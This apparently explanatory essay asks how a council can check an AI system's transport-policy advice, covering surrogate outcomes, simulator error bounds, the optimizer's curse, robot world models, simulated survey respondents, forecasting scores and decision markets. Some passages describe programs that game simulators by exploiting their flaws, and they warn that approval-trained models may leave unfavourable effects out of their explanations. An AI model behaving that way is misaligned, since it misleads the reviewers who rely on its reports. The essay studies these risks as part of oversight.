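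The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea. It enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take a placebo. In 1989 the organisers stopped the part testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final figures from the 1991 report. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

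Extra heartbeats did predict sudden death, and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to assume that suppressing the beats would also remove the danger. The beats were a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that doctors used in place of the result that mattered.

Practising doctors could hardly have discovered this for themselves. Soon after starting treatment, they could see the heart tracing improve, but that didn't show whether the drug helped the patient survive. The drugs caused roughly five extra deaths per 100 patients over the ten months. A doctor with 20 such patients would have had about one extra death on average, in a group already at high risk, and could not have known which patient would have lived without the drug. Only a comparison of many patients could reveal the harm, and the council has just one city, like a doctor with a single patient.

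The trial also led to a new claim that went beyond its evidence. Its patients had all had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors often applied the findings on flecainide to patients with other kinds of heart disease, without direct evidence. The trial did not settle whether the drug is safe for those patients.

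The doctors who prescribed the drugs were experts with a coherent explanation and good evidence for most of its steps, but the explanation was still wrong. This is only one trial, and people remember it partly because the result was such a shock, so it doesn't show how often plausible explanations turn out to be wrong.

### What a reviewer can still judge

An explanation can be useful even if nobody can confirm its conclusion, because some of its premises may be easy to check. Suppose one of the AI system's reasons is that the buses run half empty in the morning, so they can carry the extra passengers. The councillor can have someone count passengers this week. If the buses are full, that reason is wrong, whatever happens to traffic next year.

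Fok and Weld accept that explanations can expose serious faults of this kind. If a system that looks for lung cancer bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust it. But they think such obvious faults are rare, and that a system can be wrong even when its reason is believable. A recommendation can also be right when the reason for it is wrong. The full buses would not prove that the charge is a bad idea, because the council might be able to buy more buses.

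Explanations can also reveal assumptions that the reviewer would not have thought to question. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents had different prices. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed the agent's assumptions in their second study, six of the 12 participants praised the lists, and two of those six used them to find errors. In a transport plan, a useful list might show that the forecast assumes that fuel prices will stay stable, or that the charge will never rise. The councillor cannot know whether these assumptions will hold, but may know that the city has raised every other fee each year.

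Sometimes the disagreement is about what matters. Suppose the system explains that the charge is worthwhile because the time saved by all travellers is worth more than the money some of them will pay. This shows that the system added up everyone's gains and losses. A hospital cleaner who drives to work at five in the morning, before the buses start, would pay the same charge as a lawyer who could easily take the train. The councillor may think that is unfair even if every forecast is correct. No engine could settle that question, and elected representatives are supposed to decide it.

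Objections like these are possible only if the system states its premises and trade-offs openly, and training on approval could discourage that. If reviewers reject plans whose explanations mention an unfair effect, a model trained on their decisions may learn to leave such effects out. Fok and Weld mention that a system could instead present evidence for and against several options, rather than defend a single recommendation. The councillor would then see the case for bus lanes beside the case for the charge, and would have to think about both. This takes more time, and nobody could check the forecasts in either case before the vote, but an effect missing from the case for the charge may well appear in the case against it.

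## Can a simulation stand in for playing the plan out?

Before it votes, the council could try the charge in a simulated city. A simulation would restore several properties that make chess easy to check. The council could run a year with the charge in minutes, return to the start and run the same year without it, so it would have both results that Holland says nobody can observe together. But both results would be for the simulated city, and they help the council only if the real city behaves similarly.

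A chess playout is also a simulation, but its rules contain no errors, so each new position is exactly the one that would appear on a real board. A city simulator will be slightly wrong about each day, and it predicts the next day from that wrong result.

### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, compares the real world with a simulator of it. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a sharper version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. At each step the world is in some state, which brings a reward between 0 and 1, such as the share of buses that run on time that day. Suppose the simulator has the right reward for every state but slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. Let ε be the largest amount of probability it puts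 on the wrong next states in a single step. If the real chance that a road will be clear tomorrow is 80% and the simulator makes it 79%, one percentage point is misplaced, so ε is at least 0.01.

The simulator and the world start in the same state, so the first reward is right. After one step, at most ε of the probability is in the wrong place. The second step can misplace another ε, which makes at most 2ε, and after t steps the amount is at most tε. Because every reward lies between 0 and 1, this can change the expected reward at that step by at most tε. The error in the total over H steps is therefore at most

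0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

If ε is 0.001, the predicted total for a ten-step plan can be off by 0.045 out of a possible 10. For a 1,000-step plan, it can be off by about 500 out of a possible 1,000. Making the plan 100 times as long makes the possible error about 11,000 times as large.

Lobel and Parr show that this limit is too pessimistic for long plans, because it can count the same probability as misplaced more than once. After t steps, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability must still be in the right place, which lowers the limit for 1,000 steps from 500 to about 368. They also construct a case that reaches this lower limit, so it can't be reduced further without more assumptions. For example, suppose a shop is certain to stay open for all 1,000 days, but in the simulator it has a 0.1% chance each day of closing for good. The simulated shop then trades for an average of only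 about 632 days, which is about 368 too few.

That is a worst case. If the simulated shop reopened the day after each closure, the same daily error would make it lose only about one day of trading in total. So the total error depends heavily on whether the simulated city recovers from a mistake. A traffic jam clears overnight, but a shop closing for good or a driver selling her car affects every day that follows.

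Nobody knows ε for a real city. To measure it, someone would have to compare the simulator's predictions with what happens from each possible state, and the city has never been in the states that matter most, those with a charge in force.

The same reasoning limits how much the council can lose by choosing a plan in the simulator. If the predicted total for every plan is off by at most E, the plan with the highest prediction is at most 2E worse than the best plan, because its prediction may be E too high and the best plan's E too low. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if the best plan leads the others by more than twice the error, it is certain to have the highest prediction. A lead of 0.09 out of 10 is enough in the ten-step example, but the 1,000-step example would need a lead of 736 out of 1,000, even with the sharper limit.

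One alternative is to predict the final result directly, without simulating the steps in between. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the limit on error then has no term that grows with the number of steps, though the prediction isn't guaranteed to be accurate. A direct prediction also gives a reviewer only a number, with no sequence of events to examine, which is a drawback for anyone checking a reason.

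### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose the council simulates 100 versions of the charge, with different prices, hours and boundaries, and adopts the one with the greatest predicted benefit. Some versions will score too high and others too low. The adopted version is more likely to be one that scored too high, so the council should expect it to do worse than predicted, even if the simulator is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

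The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each option's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option will get, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. The same calculation for 100 equally good options gives about 2.5. If the errors in the council's simulator are typically around £1 million, the best-looking of 100 equally good schemes would look about £2.5 million better than it is.

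The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler calculated how much weaker using a simulation that contained a mistake. Their 2007 correction changed the numbers but not the general pattern. The effect also depends on errors that differ between plans. If the simulator overestimates bus speeds by the same amount in all 100 versions of the charge, all the predictions are too high, but the same version still wins. Errors are likely to differ more when the council compares a charge with something quite unlike it, such as free buses.

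The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods. In the simplest version, true values vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, the simulator's errors have standard deviation σ, and the adjusted estimate is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − m)

Suppose that transport schemes are worth £1 million on average, with τ also £1 million. A familiar kind of scheme scores £3 million in a simulator whose errors for such schemes are about £0.5 million, and a novel one scores £4 million with errors of about £2 million. The familiar scheme's estimate falls to £2.6 million and the novel one's to £1.6 million, so the familiar scheme now ranks higher. However, σ is hard to know. Averaging repeated runs removes the random variation between them, but a wrong assumption about drivers is the same in every run.

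### When a program finds the simulator's mistakes

Luck alone can produce the optimizer's curse. A program that searches for high scores can do more damage, because exploiting a flaw in the simulator may be the easiest way to get one. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Robert Feldt used a program that imitates evolution to design a system for stopping aircraft landing on a carrier. Some designs got a perfect score by applying a force so large that it would have broken up a real aircraft. The number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues later collected this case and many like it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

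Someone had written the equations in Feldt's simulator, and a person could find the faulty line. Many recent simulators for robots are world models, neural networks that have learned from video to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists impossible events they can produce: objects that pass through each other, jump to another place or disappear, and contacts that could not happen. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a robot's control program, if trained inside such a model, may learn to exploit these errors instead of learning movements that work. Its method tries to prevent this by lowering the reward for stretches of simulated video that look badly wrong, which can work only for errors that something else can detect.

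The survey therefore treats exploitation as the strictest test of a world model, and recommends checking whether a control program searching for good results can exploit the model's faults. KataGo similarly seemed nearly unbeatable until somebody trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses. An AI system that designed the congestion charge by trying thousands of versions in a simulator would have searched in the same way, whether or not anybody intended it to look for faults.

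### Robots in learned worlds

Robotics offers some of the best evidence on whether simulated results match real ones, because researchers can run the same control program in a simulation and on a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the company's video generator, Veo 2, to simulate a two-armed robot. The model receives the first images from the robot's four cameras. The control program uses the images to choose the robot's movements, the model generates the images that should follow, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

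The researchers compared eight versions of a control program on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, and ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. It also predicted which changes to a scene would cause the most trouble for the best version. Extra toys on the table mattered least, followed by a new background, and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most. Simulated and real success rates for these scene changes had a correlation of 0.86, but this is based on only a handful of conditions.

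Later studies report even closer agreement between simulated and real tests. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, generated 4,186 videos of up to 30 seconds and compared eight control programs' results in them with the programs' places on a public ranking of real-robot tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six programs. *ProWorld* (2026) used 12 combinations of a control program and a task, and *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 real and 50 simulated trials for each program.

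| Study | Correlation between simulated and real results |
|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 0.95 |
| *PlayWorld* | 0.88 |

These figures are impressive, but they are not all evidence of the same thing. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received the whole sequence of the robot's movements in advance, so it was never tested with a control program that reacts to the model's mistakes. If the movements came from real trials, they may also have revealed part of the result. For example, repeated reaches for the same cup probably mean that the robot dropped it.

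A good correlation in one laboratory also may not carry over to another. Choromanski and colleagues cite earlier work with the world model Ctrl-World as a sign that such models can evaluate control programs. In the tests for *ProWorld*, Ctrl-World reached a correlation of only 0.33, and another model, Cosmos 3 Nano, reached 0.67. *ProWorld* presents a rival model, so the comparison may be slightly unfair, but the gap is large.

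Correlation also ignores errors that shift or scale every result in the same way. If three control programs really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and the simulator predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Someone using those predictions would pick the best program but be badly misled about whether it is safe to use. Google DeepMind's simulator predicted lower success rates than the real ones, while both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were. The line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results implies that a program that always fails on the real robot would succeed about 11% of the time in the simulator. Before the researchers added examples of failure to the training data, the figure was about 18%.

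### The right result for the wrong reason

A simulator that correctly predicts how often a robot will fail could still show it failing in the wrong way. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for this problem. In one example, a robot must pick up a cloth and put it in a basket. In the reference run, the robot picks up the cloth and drops it. In the world model's version, the robot reaches for the basket instead of the cloth. Both runs count as failures, so a test that compared only success rates would miss the difference. But an engineer who relied on the world model would try to improve the robot's choice of object when the problem was its grip.

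The researchers distinguished failures where the robot attempted the wrong thing from failures where it attempted the right thing badly. On 20 tasks for two-armed robots, the world models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points on average. All seven models, including the one that best predicted success rates, also did poorly at showing which control programs tend to fail at which stage of a task.

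They then looked for small changes that turn success into failure, such as moving the basket slightly. On the same set of tasks, the world models understated the change in the success rate in 95.2% of cases. If their errors had gone equally in both directions, they would have understated it in about half. So these models tend to confirm the statement "this works as long as the basket is roughly here" even where it is false.

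For these 20 tasks, the reference was a conventional physics simulator, not a real robot, so the figures show how far the learned simulators disagree with another simulator. Zhang and colleagues also tested a real humanoid robot, but only on two tasks. Even so, the pattern matches the one in chess, where Queen chose good moves and explained them badly.

Simulated failures can still be informative. In Google DeepMind's tests, the control program was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana, a more familiar object. Other simulated scenes were too risky to try first on a real robot. In one, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so even though a pair of scissors was lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these two scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. They do not report how many of the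 dangers found in the simulator did not appear in reality.

The simulator probably reproduces mistakes like these well because the control program that reaches for the banana is the same one that will run the robot, and only its surroundings are artificial. The simulator is weakest at physical contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. A simulated city has no real part like the control program, because its drivers and shopkeepers are artificial too.

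### Simulated people

Language models may be able to simulate how people would respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the difference between the two groups' average answers is the message's effect. The researchers described many imaginary respondents to GPT-4, gave it the same material and asked how each person would answer. They then compared the averages.

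The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 across 476 effects, at least as well as people's forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it was not simply the result of memorized answers. The correlations were lower in a second collection of very large studies, each of which tested many interventions at once.

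The study has since appeared in *Nature*. In a commentary on it, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 often ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A councillor could correct for this by halving a prediction if the same factor applied to questions about road charges, but nobody has shown that it does. Combining the model's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone. The gap between predicted and real effect sizes also matters for more recent work that asks a model for the effect directly, without imaginary respondents. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) found that the best model had a typical error of 0.054 standard deviations.

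*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model mostly can't imitate individual people, although a correlation of 0.85 might suggest that it can. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article. For each outcome, the researchers measured how well differences between the twins matched differences between the people. The average correlation was about 0.20.

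| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. Nearly all of the improvement over random answers came without any information about the person.

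The two sets of results are compatible because Hewitt and colleagues compared averages between groups, and mistakes about individuals can cancel out in an average. If a message moves most people slightly in one direction, a model that treats everybody as much the same can still predict that shift. But even the twins' averages were not very accurate. They differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. By the researchers' rough calculation, this made them about as accurate as the average of ten real people's answers, which a council could collect in an afternoon.

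The mistakes also follow patterns that would matter for the charge. Peng and colleagues found that the twins varied less than people do, leaned on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, and were too rational. Simulated drivers with these faults might all take the bus as soon as it became cheaper, and the simulated hospital cleaner who has to drive at five in the morning might behave like an average commuter. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* says simulated answers can't reliably replace people's, and proposes using them as an aid within real experiments.

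Survey answers are also easier to simulate than a sequence of decisions in which people respond to each other. Max Lamparth and colleagues studied such a sequence in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams of national security experts and language models simulating those teams chose from the same military and diplomatic options. Their choices were fairly similar overall, but the models could be more aggressive and differed from the experts on particular actions. When the researchers had the models write out the players' discussion, the simulated players agreed with each other far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the simulated teams did.

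The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be better at playing a pacifist. The experts were also playing a game, so nobody knows whether they would act the same way in a real crisis. Still, a simulation that produces the same moves for cautious and reckless leaders can't test the reason "this will work because their leaders are cautious".

### Reasons that a simulation can test

The rules of chess specify how the pieces move, but they don't include the claim that a fork wins material. An engine computes what the fork does by following those rules, so a playout can show that a player's reason is false. A simulator of the charge can test some of the AI system's reasons in the same way, but not any that are built into it as assumptions.

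A council could use a simulator to test the claim that a charge will reduce the number of cars entering the centre. If the simulator has a rule that each £1 of the charge removes 3% of the original car trips, a £5 charge will cut simulated trips by 15% in every run. This result only repeats the rule, so it isn't new evidence for the claim. If the rule came from a survey of drivers or from another city's experience, that source is the evidence, and the councillor can examine it without a simulator.

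The claim that buses will run faster because there are fewer cars is different if the simulator represents individual roads and junctions, since no single rule then contains the answer. Drivers avoiding the zone might block a junction outside it that most of the bus routes pass through. The simulation would then show slower buses, a result that nobody had deliberately built in. The council could also remove cars from the simulation, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the buses speed up, which would directly test whether fewer cars make buses faster. The simulation can show only that buses will be faster if drivers respond as assumed, but even that would be useful to a council that had overlooked the junction.

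The simulator may not be able to test the claim that the shops won't be harmed, because a model of roads doesn't include customers. If the developers add a rule that spending depends on the number of visitors, the simulation can calculate what the traffic results imply for spending, but it can't show whether visitors who come by bus buy as much as those who come by car.

By changing an assumption and rerunning the simulation, a reviewer can often tell which kind of reason she is dealing with. If halving the 3% in the pricing rule halves the fall in traffic, the prediction is little more than the rule. If the buses still speed up under every plausible response by drivers, the claim about buses does not depend on getting that response exactly right. This test will not reveal faults that are the same in every run, or anything the developers left out, such as the parking just outside the boundary.

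With simulated people, the assumptions are harder to find, because nobody wrote them down as rules. If the AI system recommended the charge based on a prediction that 10,000 drivers would switch to the bus, and the same language model then plays the drivers, the simulated drivers may well switch. Their answers would come from the same training data as the recommendation, so the agreement would add little support for the prediction. It would be more informative if the simulated drivers said they wouldn't switch because the last bus leaves before their shift ends, since the councillor could check that against the timetable.

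## Can forecasts stand in for knowing the outcome?

The councillor can treat the AI system as a forecaster and score its forecasts instead of simulating the city. A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a given date. Once that date has passed, anyone can compare the probability with what happened, without knowing how the system made the forecast.

A reason has to be made more precise before anyone can score it. "Buses will run faster" could mean by 1% or by 20%, on one route or all of them, next month or in five years. If the charge started in January, the system's three reasons might become the predictions below. The figures are invented, and a real council would have to choose its own thresholds before the vote.

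| Claimed reason | Prediction | Probability | Result known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars will enter the centre | Cameras will count at least 10% fewer cars in March than in the March before the charge | 80% | April |
| Buses will run faster | Buses in the centre will be at least 5% faster on average, comparing the same two months | 70% | April |
| The shops will come to no harm | Card spending in the centre in the first year will be no more than 2% below the year before | 60% | The following January |

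The table does not test whether buses run faster *because* there are fewer cars. If that is the reason, buses should speed up most on the roads that lost the most cars and very little where traffic stayed the same, whereas new buses would help on every route. The council could therefore ask for a forecast of the difference between the two groups of routes. If the forecast came true, it would not prove the link, but that result would be unlikely if new buses were the whole explanation.

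### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. If the system gives a 70% chance that buses will be faster, it scores 0.09 if they are and 0.49 if they are not. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

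Suppose a forecaster really believes that the chance is q but reports p. The score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when she reports what she believes. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. A scoring rule is called proper when honesty gives the best expected score.

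Some scoring rules that look equally sensible are not proper. If the council used the plain distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

A single plan produces too few predictions to show whether a forecaster is any good. Suppose that every event really has an 80% chance. A forecaster who always says 80% expects a score of 0.16, where lower is better, and one who always says 60% expects 0.20. Luck changes the gap so much from question to question that it would take about 64 unrelated questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. The charge might produce a dozen questions, and a recession would affect most of them at once. So the council has to look at how the system forecasts other things.

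Developers can also use these scores to train a model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an OpenAI language model on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes became known within 7 to 90 days. They rewarded each copy using a different proper scoring rule. On 965 new questions, the copy trained with the Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165. Someone who gave every event a 28.5% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.204.

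Rewarding a model for forecasts that match real outcomes avoids a weakness of training on human approval, because a persuasive style cannot change whether an event happens. But the reward depended only on the final probability, not on the reasoning the model wrote before it. A model trained this way could forecast better while its explanations stayed as unreliable as before.

### How good AI forecasters are

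The usual human standard is the superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, uses "dataset" questions, which programs generate from records such as share prices, and "market" questions, which come from sites where people already forecast or bet on events.

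The top system came from the company Cassi AI. A test of whether it and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so luck could easily explain the gap between them. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The test therefore did not detect a difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but this does not show that they are equally accurate. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems on different questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

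In its spring 2026 tournament, the forecasting site Metaculus collected a fresh human baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same 99 questions as the ten best bots. It then combined each group's answers into a team forecast. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which could be luck (p = 0.247). For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 1.25 points is like giving the correct answer a probability of 50.6% when the other team gives it 50%. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points, which is like giving it 61% instead of 50%.

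Individual bots were weaker than their combined forecast suggests, because nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. But the bots improved a great deal within a year, and the tournament ended in April.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the claim of parity within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally forecast and update in teams. It also says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mainly require looking up data. Both are fair criticisms of the comparison. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as showing that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true of earlier tournaments but not of the one in spring 2026.

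The most serious objection is that a system could look like an excellent forecaster by repeating market prices. In ForecastBench, the forecasters see a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this with 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price when judged alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017), and the correction may be too strict for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. The test also put forecasters at a slight disadvantage because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price they saw.

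The Forecasting Research Institute also runs simple models with and without the betting-market price. On an index where answering 50% to everything scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. According to Dominus, copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models lacked the search tools of the best systems, so the 51.5 probably understates what AI can do without the price. A council is unlikely to find a busy betting market on its own congestion charge, so its system would have to forecast without a market price.

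In the Metaculus tournament, bots nearly matched the professionals without seeing their forecasts. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best AI systems forecast short-range events about as well as very good human forecasters.

### Forecasts that take years to check

Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and what petrol would cost in the United States in April. Every question had an answer by the end of May. A forecast of bus speeds in March can also be checked within months, but the council also wants to know whether the shops will still be doing well in five years.

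Evidence on longer forecasts comes mostly from human forecasters. Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly two decades and published the study as a book in 2005. He later said that their accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

That is not true of every subject. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster on the subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts. The council might therefore get a reasonable ten-year forecast of how many people will live near the centre, because that changes slowly. Shop takings are probably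 much harder to forecast, because they depend on recessions, rents and online shopping.

No current AI system has existed long enough to have a five-year record. Developers also replace their models every few months, so by the time the record exists, the council will be asking a different model.

### With the plan, or because of the plan

Even a perfect short-range forecaster could mislead the council. Questions about Tesla's deliveries or petrol prices are about what will happen, but the councillor wants to know what difference the charge will make, which needs a different kind of answer.

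One approach is to ask for two conditional forecasts of how the city will do, one if the council adopts the charge and one if it doesn't. Suppose the economy is strong half the time and weak the other half. Without the charge, a measure of the city's welfare is 80 in strong periods and 40 in weak ones, and the charge lowers it by 5 in both. The council tends to adopt charges when people have money to spare, so it adopts the charge in 90% of strong periods and 10% of weak ones.

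If a forecaster learns only that the council has adopted the charge, she should conclude that the economy is probably strong. Her two forecasts are

with the charge: 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 35 = 71

without the charge: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44

The charge lowers welfare by 5 points in every period, but the forecasts make it appear to raise welfare by 27. Both forecasts are correct, so changing them would make them less accurate, and a consistency check would find nothing wrong. The gap arises because the forecasts cover different sets of periods, mostly strong ones with the charge and mostly weak ones without it. If the council decided by tossing a coin, the forecasts would be 55 with the charge and 60 without it, which would reveal the harm.

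The error can occur even when the council follows the economy less closely. In this example, the charge looks beneficial if the council adopts it in more than about 56% of strong periods and fewer than 44% of weak ones. A modest tendency is enough because the economy changes welfare by 40 points and the charge changes it by only 5. Most local policies probably affect welfare less than the economy does, so they are exposed to this problem.

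The councillor could ask for forecasts that also assume a strong economy. She would then get 75 with the charge and 80 without it, which is the right comparison. But she has to know that the economy links the decision to the result. If councils also adopt charges when a popular mayor has just been elected, or when a new railway line is about to open, she would have to think of those as well.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, treats a conditional forecast as a forecast of an effect only when a specific person or body is making the decision, supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. A council that votes on the charge next week and shares all its private reports would meet most of these conditions, so its decision would reveal little that the forecaster doesn't already know. The last condition could fail, because the council might suspend the charge if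 trade were poor. The charge would then survive mostly in periods when trade was good. FutureSearch accepts that such fixes are partial, and worries most about decision-makers who don't notice that they have received the wrong kind of forecast.

### Could a betting market choose the plan?

A prediction market turns forecasts into prices. People trade a contract that pays £1 if an event happens, and a price of 70 pence suggests the traders put the chance at about 70%. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could guide decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on the result of each option, and the organisers cancel the bets on the options not chosen. Hanson later built on this idea with *futarchy*, a form of government in which the democratic process would set goals and betting markets would pick the policies, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing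 debate* explains.

The prices in a decision market are conditional forecasts, so they can go wrong the same way the two forecasts of 71 and 44 did. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that this makes the whole idea faulty, even if the market's prices determine the decision. One of the blog's examples uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for either coin, and the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other.

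Coin A is slightly better, but a bet on coin B is worth more. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall, nobody will flip it, and everyone who bet on it will get their money back. If they find out that it always lands heads, the bet wins. Someone later ran a version of this with real traders, who knew that the organisers would reveal the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Until the reveal, they priced B well above A.

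Dynomight also proves that no system of payouts can fix this. The effect of a choice depends partly on what would have happened in the cases where bets are cancelled. But a cancelled bet pays the same whatever would have happened, so a trader has no reason to let the price reflect her beliefs about those cases.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in the coin examples are badly biased. He thinks the bias arises because new information comes out after traders set prices but before somebody decides. His remedy is to announce when the decision will be made, decide straight after reading the prices, and let people with inside information trade. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, the organisers can hold a series of markets, each with "wait" as an option.

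One reader of Dynomight's post defends the markets on other grounds. He argues that bettors have an incentive to overpay only when the bet will probably be cancelled, so the incentive fades once an option is close to winning. Prices for unlikely options would then be unreliable, but the highest price could still belong to the best option. That would help a council choose a plan, but it would not help a councillor check a claim about how much better the plan is than the alternative.

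Other critics reply to Hanson that traders can create the bias among themselves, even when the market makes the decision. Suppose traders believe that the market approves congestion charges only in good times. Those with good news about the economy then buy contracts on the charge, which raises the contracts' price and makes approval more likely in good times. Their buying makes the belief true, even if every trader thinks the charge is slightly harmful. Nobody has run decision markets on public policy at a large enough scale to show how often this happens.

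Hanson's remedy seems reasonable when market prices determine the decision at a fixed time. But a city council would probably treat the prices as advice and vote after weeks of debate, private reports and news, which is the order of events he warns against.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes the problem as rare overall and adds another safeguard, randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. In the example with the economy, suppose the council randomly rejects 5% of the charges it was about to adopt. If traders bet on all periods without a charge, their forecast rises only from 44 to about 45.5, because the random rejections are a small part of those periods. If the bets count only when the rejection was random, 90% of the periods they cover are strong, and the forecast is 76. Comparing this with 71 under the charge reveals the true loss of five points.

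A commenter on Hanson's post suspected this and asked whether the bets would have to depend on the decision being random. They would, but then bets on having no charge would count in only 2.5% of periods in this example. Traders would have little to gain by correcting a wrong price, and a company that sells cameras for the charge could push down the forecast for "no charge" while risking little of its own money.

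### Why honest advice may require a gamble

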